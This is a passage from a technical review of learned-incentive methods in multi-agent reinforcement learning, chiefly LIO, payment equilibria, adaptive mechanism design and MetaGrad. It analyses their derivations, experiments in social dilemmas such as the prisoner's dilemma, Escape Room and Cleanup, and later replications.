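A2 therefore becomes more cooperative exactly when the incentive for cooperating exceeds the incentive for defecting by more than 1, regardless of A1's behaviour, $p_1$.

After both agents have updated, A1's extrinsic return is $(-2 + 2p_2' - p_1')/(1-\gamma)$. A1's incentives affect it only through $p_2'$. Raising $\eta_C$ by one unit raises $p_2'$ by $\beta/(1-\gamma)$, and raising $\eta_D$ lowers it by the same amount. With a step size of $\delta$ for the incentives, A1's updates are

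$$\eta_C \leftarrow \eta_C + 2\,\frac{\delta\beta}{(1-\gamma)^2}, \qquad \eta_D \leftarrow \eta_D - 2\,\frac{\delta\beta}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

The 2 is how much more reward A1 gets when A2 cooperates than when A2 defects. Yang and colleagues derive it as an average of $-1-(-3)$ and $0-(-2)$, weighted by how likely A1 is to cooperate or defect. Both differences equal 2, so the weights don't matter. The expression also contains the incentives that A1 receives from A2, but these cancel.

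The gap between the two incentives therefore widens by the same amount in every round, whatever the policies are. It eventually exceeds 1, and from then on A2's probability of cooperating rises until it reaches 1. A2's incentives have the same effect on A1, so both end up cooperating.

Cooperation can fall before it rises. Suppose both step sizes are 0.001 and the discount factor is 0.99, as in the experiments. Incentives start at zero and cannot go negative, and each agent starts by cooperating half the time. Both agents' probabilities of cooperating fall to zero in the first six rounds because the incentives are still far too small. The incentive for cooperating grows by 0.02 per round and reaches 1 after 50 rounds. About 30 rounds later, both agents cooperate every time.

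The result depends only partly on these payoffs, which simplify the algebra. *On Learning Stable Cooperation in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma with Paid Incentives* (Sun, Pieroth and colleagues, 2022) derives the same updates for general payoffs. The value of A2's cooperation to A1 then depends on whether A1 cooperates, so the incentives grow at a varying rate. But that value is positive in both cases in any prisoner's dilemma, so without a charge for incentives the gap keeps widening.

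### What the proof assumes

The proof uses exact gradients. Real agents estimate theirs from sampled episodes, and a bad sample can move an incentive the wrong way.

It also uses a stateless game. Without memory, neither player can play tit-for-tat, so only incentives can make cooperation worthwhile. The experiments instead used a game in which each agent sees what both did in the previous round.

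The example above treats a policy as a single probability. The update acts on that probability directly and is just as strong at zero as anywhere else, so A2's probability of cooperating could recover after falling to zero. If A2's policy were a sigmoid, like the one in the lever example, its update would be multiplied by $p_2(1-p_2)$, and A1's incentive update would be multiplied by both that factor and the matching one for $p_2'$. These factors are positive, so the updates would keep the right sign, but they would become tiny as A2 stopped cooperating. Forced exploration helps with this problem, and the agents in the experiments began by acting entirely at random.

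The proof also assumes that giving incentives has no cost, and its result depends on this assumption more than on any other. The experiments made the same assumption, with a cost coefficient of 0.

### Adding the cost

It is easy to put LIO's cost term back into these equations. A1 gives $\eta_C$ only when A2 cooperates, so one more unit of $\eta_C$ costs $\alpha p_2/(1-\gamma)$, where $\alpha$ is the cost coefficient. The same unit brings in $2\beta/(1-\gamma)^2$. The incentive for cooperating therefore grows only while

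$$\frac{2\beta}{1-\gamma} > \alpha\, p_2 .$$

With $\beta = 0.001$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, the left-hand side is 0.2. At full cost ($\alpha = 1$), the incentive for cooperating grows until A2 cooperates a fifth of the time, then shrinks. The incentive for defecting still falls to zero, because the cost only lowers it further.

The updates now balance at only one point, where A1 offers exactly 1 and A2 cooperates with probability 0.2, but they don't settle there either. If we rerun the earlier example with two identical agents and the full cost, the probability of cooperating swings between 0 and about 0.43. Each time cooperation becomes common, the cost of the incentive rises, and the incentive falls below the level needed to sustain cooperation.

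Sun and colleagues found the same kind of limit when they subtracted the incentives an agent gave from its own reward. For two agents with identical starting points and these payoffs, they proved that cooperation is sustained if $2\beta/(1-\gamma)$ is at least 1, where $\beta$ is the step size and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. Otherwise, the probability of cooperating never converges to 1. At a discount factor of 0.99, the condition requires a step size of at least 0.005. In their simulations, cooperation oscillated at a step size of 0.004 and became permanent at 0.005. With different payoffs, it settled at an intermediate level, which they calculated to be about 0.135.

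The agents can, however, give more than cooperation is worth to them. The incentive settled at 2.5 with a step size of 0.005 and rose to the maximum of 3 with a step size of 0.006, although the cooperation it produces is worth only 2. The gradient omits the effect of a larger incentive on how often A2 cooperates, and therefore on how often A1 has to give the incentive. Including that term replaces the 2 in the condition with $2 - (\eta_C - \eta_D)$, and the incentive for cooperating then stops growing before it reaches 2. The excess did no harm in the simulations because each agent received as much as it gave.

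This is consistent with the theorem, which assumes that agents incur no cost, but it limits what we can conclude from the theorem. With the same step size and discount factor, permanent cooperation is still possible with a cost coefficient of up to 0.2. A coefficient as small as the $10^{-4}$ used in Cleanup would therefore make no difference in this idealized game, while charging the full cost would prevent permanent cooperation.

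Despite this limit, A1 would still benefit from buying cooperation, because it could pay A2 slightly more than 1 per round forever and gain 2 per round in return. As in the lever example, the incentive looks too expensive only because LIO compares its whole cost with the benefit from a single update.

The threshold of 0.2 also applies to the infinitely repeated game in the proof. In the experiments an episode lasted five rounds, which would reduce the factor $1/(1-\gamma)$ from 100 to about 4.9 and the threshold to about 0.01. Even that is only a rough guide, because those agents had neural-network policies, whose probabilities don't change in proportion to the step size.

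### The simulations

Yang and colleagues trained LIO agents for 60,000 episodes in the version of the game with one round of memory, and repeated the experiment 20 times. Two LIO agents came close to a joint reward of −2 per round, the best possible. Yang and colleagues also paired one LIO agent with an ordinary policy-gradient learner, which could receive incentives but not give them. This pair's joint reward ended up near −3, with the ordinary learner cooperating and the LIO agent defecting.

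The table puts these results next to Foerster and colleagues' figures for LOLA and ordinary learners, doubled to give joint rewards.

| Pair | Joint extrinsic reward per round |
|---|---|
| Two ordinary learners | −3.96 |
| One LIO agent, one ordinary learner | about −3 |
| Two LOLA agents, sampled gradients | −2.34 |
| Two LOLA agents, exact gradients | −2.12 |
| Two LIO agents | about −2 |

The comparison with LOLA is loose, since the training set-ups differed and LIO had an extra way to influence the other agent, with no penalty for using it. The two methods may also reach cooperation in different ways. LOLA agents mostly learned tit-for-tat, whereas in the game that Yang and colleagues analysed, a LIO agent cooperates because the other agent rewards it for cooperating.

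The proof's equations also predict the mixed pair's result. The ordinary learner gives no incentives, so the LIO agent's probability of cooperating changes in proportion to $0 - 0 - 1 = -1$ and falls to zero. The LIO agent's incentives push the ordinary learner toward cooperating.

Altmann, Phan and colleagues (2026) independently tested the symmetric case in *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards*, using LIO as a baseline for their own rival method. In 20 runs on the same payoffs, with episodes of 150 rounds, LIO reached a high rate of cooperation. Its cooperation deteriorated when they multiplied all the payoffs by a constant, even though the game was strategically the same. LIO also did worse when the payoffs changed during training.

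This weakness doesn't appear in the theorem because the proof puts no limit on the incentives. If every payoff is multiplied by 10, an agent loses 10 by cooperating, but A1 gains 20 from A2's cooperation, so the incentives grow ten times faster and still become large enough. The agents that Yang and colleagues trained can offer at most 3, so they could never offer enough once the payoffs had more than tripled. One of the changes that Altmann and colleagues tried multiplied the payoffs by at least 10 from the start, and another raised them gradually to five times their original size. They attributed the failure to the size of LIO's learned incentives being tied to the scale of the rewards. Someone using LIO would therefore need to know roughly how much an agent loses by cooperating before choosing the maximum incentive.

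### Who gains once payments count

The joint rewards above leave out incentives. In the mixed pair, the LIO agent gets 0 per round from the game and the ordinary learner gets −3, which looks like plain exploitation. But the ordinary learner also receives an incentive, and it must be worth more than 1, or defecting would be better. If we call the incentive $x$ and take it out of the giver's reward, the outcomes look like this:

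| Outcome | A1 after payments | A2 after payments | Joint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both defect, nobody pays | −2 | −2 | −4 |
| A1 defects and pays $x$, A2 cooperates | $-x$ | $-3 + x$ | −3 |
| Both cooperate and pay each other $x$ | −1 | −1 | −2 |

At a price just above 1, A1 ends up with about −1 and A2 with about −2, so A1 takes nearly all the gain over mutual defection. As the price rises towards 2, the gain shifts to A2. Above 2, A1 would have done better not to pay. At the ceiling of 3, the payer would get −3 and the recipient 0, the reverse of their extrinsic rewards. With a cost coefficient of 0, nothing in LIO's objective keeps the price below 2.

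*Games with Payments between Learning Agents* (Kolumbus, Halpern and Tardos, 2024) studies the case where the payer does bear the cost. In its model, people choose payment rules for their learning agents, which then play the game many times. The agents can use any learning rule that does about as well in the long run as the best single action. For prisoner's dilemmas with these relative payoffs, the paper describes two equilibria, which mirror each other. In each, one player's agent defects and pays the other's agent slightly more than 1 to cooperate, while the other player pays nothing. The payer also promises the maximum payment whenever its own agent cooperates, which stops the other player from buying that agent's cooperation. The outcome is the same as for the mixed pair, but the payment stays near 1.

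Both players do at least as well in these equilibria as they would by defecting. Kolumbus and colleagues proved this for payment equilibria in two-player games generally. But the joint reward is −3, which is worse than the −2 that was available.

The table shows why a self-interested agent that gives incentives might stop there. With incentives near 1, A1 gets about −1 whether it defects and gives A2 an incentive or both agents cooperate and give each other incentives. If A1 starts cooperating, it loses 1 in the game and gets about 1 back from A2, so the whole gain of about 1 per round goes to A2. A1 therefore has no reason to move to mutual cooperation unless A2 gives it an incentive to, and an ordinary policy-gradient learner can't give one.

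Mutual cooperation can be stable too. With these payoffs, if each player pays slightly more than 1 for the other's cooperation, neither can gain more than a tiny amount by changing its payment rule. Agents that optimize individually can reach either outcome, depending on who is able to pay. Two LIO agents cooperate because each uses its incentive function on the other.

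## What did the original experiments find?

Two LIO agents in the prisoner's dilemma end up doing the same thing, but in the other two games that Yang and colleagues used, agents do best when they do different things. In the Escape Room, one agent has to pull the lever while another leaves by the door, and in Cleanup, one has to clear waste from a river while another picks apples. Pulling the lever and clearing the waste earn nothing from the environment, so each agent is better off if the others do them.

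Yang and colleagues compared LIO with six other kinds of agent:

| Agents | How they can influence each other | Games |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary learners | Only through their moves | Both |
| Discrete give-reward agents | An extra action sends a fixed reward | Both |
| Continuous give-reward agents | An extra action sends any amount up to 2 | Both |
| LOLA agents | Either kind of give-reward action, learned with LOLA's rule | Escape Room |
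| Inequity-averse agents | Only through their moves, but each loses reward for being ahead of the others | Cleanup |
| Centralised agents | Trained together on the sum of their rewards | Cleanup |

The centralised agents don't face a dilemma and serve as an approximate upper limit on performance. A discrete give-reward agent chooses a move and also decides, for each other agent, whether to send it a reward. In the Escape Room, its three moves therefore become six actions with one partner and twelve with two. Yang and colleagues tried rewards of 1.1, 1.5 and 2, all large enough to outweigh the penalty for pulling the lever, and chose 2.

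The comparison between LIO and give-reward agents changes both how agents learn to give rewards and how they are penalised for giving them. The penalty affects a give-reward agent's policy but not an LIO agent's, which favours LIO. Give-reward agents might have done better with a smaller penalty, although they still would have received no credit for a reward's later benefits.

### The Escape Room

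Yang and colleagues trained each method 20 times on the two-agent game ER(2, 1) and the three-agent game ER(3, 2). LIO came close to the best possible collective returns of 9 and 8. A decentralised version, which has to estimate the other agents' policies, also solved both games but learned more slowly. Give-reward agents and LOLA agents solved the game in only some runs.

*IQ-Flow* (2023), which builds on LIO's code for the Escape Room, confirmed that policy-gradient agents without incentives do poorly in the game, in groups of five and ten. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose, 2026) trained agents that estimate how well others are doing by imagining themselves in the others' place. The best of these agents beat ordinary learners in both the Escape Room and Cleanup.

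To find out which actions LIO rewarded, Yang and colleagues sorted the agents by their final policies. They called an agent a "Cooperator" if it was more likely to go to the lever than the door, and a "Winner" if it was more likely to go to the door. They then looked at the incentives each type had received for each action during training. Cooperators received incentives for pulling the lever and almost nothing for anything else. By the end of training, Winners received almost nothing for any action.

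The pattern was less clear earlier in training. A NeurIPS reviewer of Yang and colleagues' paper noticed that in the three-agent game, Winners seemed to get about as much for pulling the lever as Cooperators did. Yang and colleagues replied that by episode 50,000, Cooperators still received between 0.5 and 1 for pulling the lever, while the Winner's incentives had fallen to zero. The early similarity may come from the design of the network. Its output is a sigmoid multiplied by the maximum incentive of 2, so an untrained network typically gives about 1 for any action by any agent.

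The same reviewer suggested that the cost of incentives separates the roles, since Cooperators learn to stop rewarding Winners because of it. On this view, a lower cost would make the roles less distinct and reduce the collective return. Yang and colleagues agreed that varying the cost would be informative.

LIO also needed a lot of exploration. Yang and colleagues tuned exploration separately for each method, varying one setting at a time. In the three-agent game, LIO agents still made 30% of their choices at random at the end of the exploration schedule, the highest level tried. Ordinary learners and discrete give-reward agents did best with 5%. That much randomness would be harmful in many real tasks.

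### When only one agent can pay

In the asymmetric Escape Room, only A2 can pull the lever. Yang and colleagues made A1 an LIO agent and A2 an ordinary policy-gradient learner, and let A1 see A2's move before choosing its own. The pair quickly reached a combined return of about 9, the maximum. When A1 had a discrete give-reward action instead, it did no better than an ordinary learner. LOLA with give-reward actions found the solution in only two of 20 runs. A baseline in which A1 learned on a slower timescale than A2 also improved, but much more gradually than LIO.

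Because the roles are fixed, this test better isolates the problem of incentivizing another learner than the symmetric game does. It also shows how A1 and A2 divide the gain. A2's average reward, including incentives, stayed between −1 and 0, so A2 would have done better by standing still, which earns 0.

Yang and colleagues explain that A1 doesn't have to keep giving incentives above 1. Once early incentives have biased A2's policy towards pulling the lever, A2 explores less and may never go back to standing still, even if the incentive no longer covers the penalty. A policy that assigns nearly all its probability to one action also changes slowly. A1 can therefore give large enough incentives to get A2 reliably pulling the lever, then reduce them. The incentives of 0.5 to 1 in the three-agent game are also smaller than the penalty for pulling the lever.

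This weakens the idea that LIO finds a deal that benefits both sides. Such a deal exists in the Escape Room, but LIO's objective requires only that the recipient's next update goes in the giver's favor, or that the recipient has more or less stopped learning. The recipient doesn't have to benefit. The collective return would still be 9 if A2 had received a fair share.

### Using one episode instead of two

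Yang and colleagues' one-episode version of LIO, which skips the validation trajectory, did worse than the full method in the asymmetric Escape Room and gave A2 too much reward. In this version, A1 evaluates A2's new policy using the same episode that A2 learned from. It corrects for the change in policy with importance sampling, which gives more weight to actions that the new policy makes more likely and less to the others. For example, if A2's probability of pulling the lever falls from 0.2 to 0.144, an episode in which it pulled the lever counts 0.72 times as much.

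The overpayment plausibly comes from importance sampling, which gives a correct average if the new policy doesn't depend on the episode being reweighted. Here the episode produced the new policy, so a lucky outcome counts twice, once when A2 learns from it and again when A1 judges what A2 has learned.

The earlier lever example shows how large this error can be. A2 pulls with probability 0.2 and learns from single episodes, and A1 receives 10 whenever A2 pulls. With a fresh episode, A1's average gain was 0.197 per unit of incentive. If A1 reuses the original episode, it calculates a gain of about 4.9 whenever A2 pulls and zero otherwise:

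$$0.2 \times \frac{10}{0.2} \times p'(1-p') \times 0.8 \approx 0.98, \qquad p' \approx 0.144.$$

The factor of 0.8 is the effect of one unit of incentive on A2's parameter after an episode in which A2 pulls the lever. The result, 0.98, is five times too high. A1 would raise its incentive because 0.98 is well above the expected cost of 0.2, but the correct figure is slightly below that cost. The error is a factor of $1/p$, so it is largest when A2 rarely pulls the lever and disappears as A2 learns to pull it every time.

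The experiment therefore doesn't settle whether the fresh episode has to come from the updated policies. Yang and colleagues could have tested this by playing a second episode with the old policies and reweighting it. The second episode would be independent of A2's update, so any remaining disadvantage would come from the reweighting.

### Cleanup

Cleanup is a larger game that researchers had already used to study cooperation. Waste builds up in a river on one side of a grid, and apples grow on the other side. An agent gets a reward of 1 for each apple it collects. Apples grow more slowly as waste builds up, and above a certain level of waste they don't grow at all. Each episode begins with waste above that level and no apples on the map. An agent can clear waste by firing a cleaning beam, but this brings it no reward, and others can collect the apples that grow as a result.

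*Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026) describes a different version of the game, in which agents lose 1 reward each time they fire the cleaning beam and also have a penalty beam. An agent that uses the penalty beam loses 1 reward, while its target loses 50 and is removed from the game for 25 steps.

Yang and colleagues used a simpler version with two agents, episodes of 50 steps and maps of 7 by 7 and 10 by 10 squares. They made the larger map harder by having apples reappear less often and stop growing at a lower level of waste. Each agent could see the whole map. They also removed the beam that agents use against each other, and fixed every agent to face upwards, so an agent had to walk to the river to clean it and couldn't clean it from among the apples.

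They argue that this makes the dilemma harder, because a cleaner has to leave the apples to the other agent. But having only two agents makes it easier in another way, because a cleaner shares the apples with only one rival and so keeps more of the benefit of its work. The usual evidence that Cleanup is a social dilemma comes from larger groups. *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game* (2025) describes a 2018 test by Hughes and colleagues with reinforcement-learning agents. An agent earned more by free-riding on four cooperators than by joining them, yet did better when all five cooperated than when nobody did. That result may not hold for two agents on a small map.

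Yang and colleagues trained each method five times. On both maps, LIO agents collected clearly more apples than ordinary actor-critic learners and inequity-averse agents, and nearly as many as the centralised agents. One LIO agent spent most of its time cleaning, while the other collected nearly all the apples and gave incentives to the agent that cleaned.

The ordinary learners cleaned the river, which suggests that the dilemma was milder than in the Escape Room. But once apples had grown, both agents left the river and competed for them. On a web page of example behaviour, *Learning to Incentive Other Learning Agents*, Yang and colleagues describe the inequity-averse agents as partly cooperative, without a clear cleaner or harvester. This may be because they penalised these agents for being ahead but not for being behind. A harvester that collected almost all the apples would lose reward,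 so the penalty discouraged the split between cleaner and harvester that brought LIO the most apples.

LIO's main advantage in this game was therefore specialization. But the total number of apples doesn't show how well the cleaner did, because almost all its reward had to come from the harvester. Mohamed and colleagues found that the most productive arrangements in their experiments often left one agent with almost nothing, so they also report the lowest individual return. In a four-agent Cleanup experiment with a different method, *Learning to Balance Altruism and Self-interest Based on Empathy in Mixed-Motive Games* likewise describes a run in which one agent did all the cleaning and collected no apples, though gifts from the other three narrowed the gap. A similar breakdown for LIO would show whether the harvester gave the cleaner a substantial share or just enough to keep it at the river.

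### What the harvester rewarded

The river could end up clean even if the harvester rewarded the wrong behavior, so Yang and colleagues tested what LIO's incentive function had learned. They saved copies of the harvester during training and paired them with three scripted partners. One cleaned waste, another fired the cleaning beam but missed, and the third moved around in the river without cleaning. They ran 20 episodes for each measurement.

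On the smaller map, the harvester gave considerably more reward for successful cleaning than for missed shots after 10,000, 30,000 and 35,000 episodes. Its incentive function received a direct signal that the other agent had fired, but the signal was the same whether the shot hit or missed, so it must have learned to tell the difference from the image of the map.

After 40,000 episodes, the harvester also rewarded missed shots. When another reviewer asked why, Yang and colleagues replied that its real partner had by then learned to clean successfully every time, so the harvester may have "forgotten" the difference. LIO's equations make this explanation plausible. LIO computes both the benefit and the cost of an incentive from actions the partner actually takes. If the partner stops missing, nothing directly corrects the reward for a miss, while updates for successful shots keep changing the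 network that produces both rewards.

The mistake was harmless with that partner, but a new partner could earn rewards by firing at nothing. Yang and colleagues suggest keeping exploration high enough that agents continue to make mistakes, as they did in the Escape Room, where the incentives remained correct. In Cleanup, however, random moves waste time that an agent could spend cleaning or picking apples. When tuning LIO, they tried two levels of exploration and chose the lower, 5% random choices, for both maps. Even at that level, an agent on the smaller map cleaned consistently, then temporarily stopped at around episode 30,000.

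Guresti, Vanlioglu and Ure (2025), in *Empirical Robustness Analysis of Learning to Incentivize Other Self-interested Agents*, tested whether LIO stays stable in Cleanup when the trained incentive functions are frozen and the agents' exploration is reset. They concluded that LIO doesn't reliably produce incentives that keep working after they are frozen. This makes it risky to train an incentive function with LIO and then use it as a fixed payment rule.

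Guresti and colleagues also found that LIO is sensitive to random starting positions and to whether the incentive function has helpful assumptions built in. Yang and colleagues built in one such assumption by giving the incentive function a signal for whether the other agent fired its cleaning beam, in place of that agent's full action. This made learning easier because the function didn't have to learn which action mattered. They gave the continuous give-reward agents the same signal, so it doesn't explain LIO's advantage over them.

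### What the reviewers questioned

The public reviews were favourable overall, but one reviewer wanted more baselines and larger groups. The largest experiment in the submitted paper had only three agents. Yang and colleagues replied by adding a five-agent Escape Room, in which LIO reached the best possible return of 17. They argued that the calculation treats each giver and recipient as a pair, so it needn't become unmanageable as groups grow.

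The same reviewer asked for a comparison with Social Influence, a method that rewards agents for affecting what others do. Yang and colleagues had no public code for it, so they compared published scores. In the original five-agent Cleanup, inequity-averse agents scored about 250 after 160 million steps, while Social Influence scored 200 after 300 million. Because LIO had beaten inequity aversion in their own experiments, they inferred that it would also compare well with Social Influence.

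This inference is weak because the published scores come from a five-agent game, while LIO's result comes from a two-agent game with different rules, in which a penalty for being ahead may hurt more. The reviewer nevertheless raised the score of Yang and colleagues' paper, citing "additional experiments with the Social Influence paper", although the reply contained no new experiment with that method. The meta-review treats the concerns about the evaluation as resolved.

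Another reviewer asked what the "currency of reward" would be outside these games. In the experiments, a recipient can't refuse an incentive and learns from it exactly as it does from an apple. The experimenters also chose the maximum incentive based on what an agent gives up by cooperating, so the results show that LIO can find the right action to reward when given a suitable range, but not that it can find the range.

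### LIO in other researchers' experiments

The public code for the experiments, *Learning to Incentivize Others*, includes LIO and the baselines. Later papers have used LIO for comparison, with less favourable results than the original ones. *Learning to Balance Altruism and Self-interest* tested LIO in four games with five runs each, including a version of Cleanup with four agents on an 8 by 8 map, where agents have to walk onto the waste to remove it. The paper reports that LIO "struggles to perform well" in all four games, and that having to set the size of incentives by hand is an obstacle to using it in new games.

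Altmann and colleagues found a similar gap when they trained LIO 20 times in the Coin game. Each coin has the colour of one of the agents. An agent gets 1 for picking up any coin, but if the coin is another agent's colour, that other agent loses 2. With two agents, LIO agents picked up their own colour less reliably than agents trained with Altmann and colleagues' method, DRIVE, or with MATE, an older method in which agents exchange rewards of a fixed size. Published results for POLA were also better than LIO's. LIO also did worse than DRIVE and MATE with four agents, and in Harvest, where 12 agents have to leave enough apples for more to grow.

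Both papers propose alternatives to LIO, and researchers usually have more reason to tune their own method than a baseline. Altmann and colleagues chose their common training settings on the prisoner's dilemma and the two-agent Coin game and used most of them unchanged elsewhere, whereas Yang and colleagues tuned LIO separately for the Escape Room and Cleanup. The maximum incentive may also have limited LIO's performance. Altmann and colleagues set it to the largest penalty in each game, which is 0.25 in Harvest. An agent that leaves an apple on the tree in Harvest gives up a reward of 1, so no single agent could give another a large enough incentive to make up for it, although several together could.

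## How has the calculation been extended, and does looking further ahead help?

LIO differentiates one agent's rewards to others through a single learning update by each recipient. Other methods replace that agent with an outside planner that rewards everyone to raise the group's total return, differentiate through several updates in a row, or do both. The planner method came first, two years before LIO.

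### A planner for two players

*Adaptive Mechanism Design* (Baumann, Graepel and Shawe-Taylor, 2018) added a planner to games between two learners. The planner makes no moves, but it sees what both players do and gives each a reward or a fine to raise $W(\theta_1, \theta_2)$, the sum of their extrinsic returns.

The players learn by policy gradient from their own rewards plus the planner's. Let $V_i$ be player $i$'s extrinsic return, and let $V_i^\eta$ be the return it gets from a planner with parameters $\eta$. The player's next step is

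$$\Delta\theta_i = \beta \nabla_{\theta_i}\left(V_i + V_i^\eta\right).$$

Like a LOLA agent, the planner predicts this step and uses a first-order Taylor expansion to estimate the result:

$$W(\theta_1 + \Delta\theta_1, \theta_2 + \Delta\theta_2) \approx W(\theta_1, \theta_2) + \sum_i (\Delta\theta_i)^\top \nabla_{\theta_i} W.$$

Neither $W$ nor $V_i$ depends directly on $\eta$, so the derivative with respect to $\eta$ is

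$$\beta \sum_i \left(\nabla_\eta \nabla_{\theta_i} V_i^\eta\right)^\top \nabla_{\theta_i} W.$$

The mixed derivative measures how player $i$'s next step changes with the incentives, and $\nabla_{\theta_i} W$ measures how the group's gain changes with player $i$'s policy. LIO multiplies the same two derivatives, but evaluates the second at the updated policies, while the planner uses the old ones. In the lever example with a step size of 1, this changes the gain per unit of incentive from 0.244 to 0.256. The difference shrinks with the step size.

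A planner with unlimited funds wouldn't need to learn any of this. It could pay each player the other's reward, which would give both the same goal. Baumann and colleagues capped each incentive at 3 and tested the planner in three games. In all of them, two cooperators get 3 each and two defectors get 1 each, but the games differ in what happens when only one player cooperates. The percentages in this table are the probability that both players cooperate, averaged over ten runs:

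| Game | Lone defector gets | Lone cooperator gets | No planner | With planner | After switch-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 4 | 0 | 0.004% | 98.7% | 0.48% |
| Chicken | 3.5 | 2 | 3.7% | 99.0% | 53.8% |
| Stag Hunt | 2 | 0 | 0.004% | 99.1% | 99.6% |

The players trained for 4,000 episodes with the planner, then for another 4,000 without it. Cooperation survived the planner's removal in Stag Hunt, where a player whose partner cooperates does best by cooperating too, but it collapsed in the prisoner's dilemma. Results in Chicken varied widely between runs. The planner had less room to improve the joint reward in that game, because without it one player usually defected while the other cooperated, giving them 5.44 out of a possible 6.

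The planner's total incentives shrank over time, even where cooperation depended on them. In the prisoner's dilemma, it first rewarded cooperation. Once the players cooperated reliably, it penalized defection instead, which kept the total near zero because defection was rare. An LIO agent can't make this switch because it can't give negative incentives.

These results used exact values for the returns. When the planner estimated the returns from episodes, mutual cooperation fell to 61.3% in the prisoner's dilemma and 52.2% in Chicken, but stayed at 96.0% in Stag Hunt. Average incentives in the prisoner's dilemma also rose from 0.77 to 3.31 per round. The estimate multiplies derivatives of the log-probabilities of the planner's and the player's choices, much like LOLA's sampled shaping term, which is a likely source of noise. The planner still had access to the players' policies in this test,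 although the paper also describes how it could estimate them from behaviour.

Baumann and colleagues also tried a planner that could only move reward from one player to the other. Chicken was unaffected, at 98.9%, but Stag Hunt fell to 69.2% with very large differences between runs. Transfers can't make mutual defection worse for both players or mutual cooperation better for both, and Stag Hunt needs one of these.

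The method proved harder to use outside matrix games. Baumann (2022), in *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence*, tried it in the Coin game on a 3 by 3 grid, with five runs of 250,000 episodes. The agents cooperated more than agents that take every coin, but cooperation varied between runs and was never complete. Learning took more than 100,000 episodes, and in one run a learner ended up with a reward well below the zero it would have expected if both agents had taken every coin. The cap of 1 on incentives may have contributed. A fine of 1 only cancels the reward for taking the wrong coin, so the planner would also have to reward the learner for leaving it alone.

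### MetaGrad: a planner that measures the result

In 2022, Yang and colleagues combined the planner with LIO's validation trajectory. In their method, called MetaGrad, a central designer sets the incentives, waits for the agents to update, and measures the group's return in a new episode. The incentives can be tax rates as well as payments added to a reward, because MetaGrad only requires that each agent's reward depend smoothly on them.

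The agents can make $M$ updates before the designer makes one. Write one agent's updates as $\theta_{j+1} = \theta_j + \beta g_j(\theta_j, \eta)$, where $g_j$ is its policy gradient on the $j$th batch of experience. The chain rule then gives

$$\nabla_\eta \theta_M = \beta \sum_{j=0}^{M-1} (I + \beta H_{M-1}) \cdots (I + \beta H_{j+1}) \, \nabla_\eta g_j, \qquad H_k = \nabla_{\theta_k} g_k.$$

The term $\nabla_\eta g_j$ is the direct effect of the incentives on update $j$. The product of matrices carries that effect through the later updates. With $M = 1$ there are no later updates, so the product disappears and the formula is the same as LIO's. With a larger $M$, the matrices $H_k$ bring in second derivatives of the agent's objective, which LIO avoids.

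The full chain is even longer, because an incentive that changes one agent's policy also changes what the others experience and learn from next. *Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Policy Gradients via Opponent-Aware Basin Entry* (2026) studies a method for ordinary opponent shaping whose gradient has separate terms for an agent's own future updates and for those of its peers. MetaGrad avoids the peer terms by collecting all $M$ batches before the first update, but its later updates then use data from policies the agents no longer follow.

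MetaGrad also needs only one new episode per round, half as many as LIO, because it reuses each round's validation trajectory as the next round's training trajectory.

The designer's own update borrows from proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm that discourages large changes to a policy. The designer maximises the average of

$$\min\left(\rho_t A_t,\; \text{clip}(\rho_t, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\, A_t\right).$$

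Here $A_t$ measures how much better the group did after the agents' actions at step $t$ than the designer had predicted. In standard PPO, $\rho_t$ is the probability of the recorded actions under the new policy, divided by their probability when the agents took them. In MetaGrad, the probability under the new policy depends on $\eta$ through what the agents learned. Clipping removes any benefit from changing the probability by more than a factor of $1 \pm \epsilon$. Clipping has an effect only if the designer takes several steps on the same data, since $\rho_t$ is exactly 1 at the start.

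### How well MetaGrad worked

In the Escape Room with five agents, two must pull the lever and the other three can leave, earning 30 in total. Subtracting 2 in penalties and slightly over 2 in incentives gives a best total of about 26. With ten agents and five pullers, the best total is about 40. MetaGrad reached both totals. The collective returns reported for LIO, unlike these figures, do not subtract the incentives.

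In the two-agent game, the agent that pulled the lever received slightly more than 1 for doing so for most of training, enough to cover its penalty. In LIO's asymmetric game, the puller ended up worse off than if it had stood still.

Yang and colleagues compared MetaGrad with a designer trained by ordinary reinforcement learning, the central version of a give-reward agent. The designer solved the Escape Room in only one of eight runs. That run used the same random seed as the search for the designer's training settings, so its success may have come from tuning. In the two-agent game, Baumann and colleagues' planner learned more slowly than MetaGrad, and Yang and colleagues stopped its runs at 6,000 episodes because it was unstable.

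On the 7 by 7 Cleanup map with two agents, MetaGrad rewarded one agent for cleaning while the other collected apples, and the group's return was high. Under the ordinary designer, the agents sometimes cleaned but then competed for the apples.

The simulated economy, in which agents of differing skill gather, trade and build, was a larger test. The designer sets seven marginal tax rates at the start of each of ten tax periods per episode, and the revenue is shared equally. The designer's objective, called social welfare, is the agents' total coins multiplied by a measure of how equally the coins are distributed. With four runs per method, MetaGrad achieved higher welfare than the ordinary designer and a fixed schedule of US federal tax rates. When the agents had first trained without taxes, MetaGrad still beat the ordinary designer, but it beat the federal rates in only three runs because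 its welfare dropped suddenly in the other.

The ordinary designer came closer to MetaGrad here than in the other games, because every tax rate gives it some signal, even though the signal arrives late. A late signal can still be useful if tax rates and behaviour change slowly, because the designer is then likely to set similar rates in the next episode and credit the delayed effect to roughly the right choice. In the Escape Room, a payment that is too small has no effect to credit, even if the designer repeats it.

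The economy is also a less clean test of the gradient, because Yang and colleagues tuned the agents' learning rates separately for each designer. In the runs with pre-trained agents, the agents' learning rate under MetaGrad was about a thirtieth of their rate under the ordinary designer. Each method therefore had agents that suited it, but a real incentivizer usually can't choose its recipients' learning rates.

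### When the first effect is misleading

MetaGrad allows any number of agent updates, but every experiment used $M = 1$. One run in the economy shows why that might be a problem.

The agents in this run had already trained without taxes. By episode 1,300, the designer was taxing skilled agents so heavily that incomes after redistribution were almost equal. Measured welfare was high because equality had risen immediately and production had not yet fallen. The agents then learned that earning more was hardly worth the effort, and productivity reached its lowest point near episode 8,900. The designer changed its tax rates, and productivity recovered between episodes 25,000 and 100,000.

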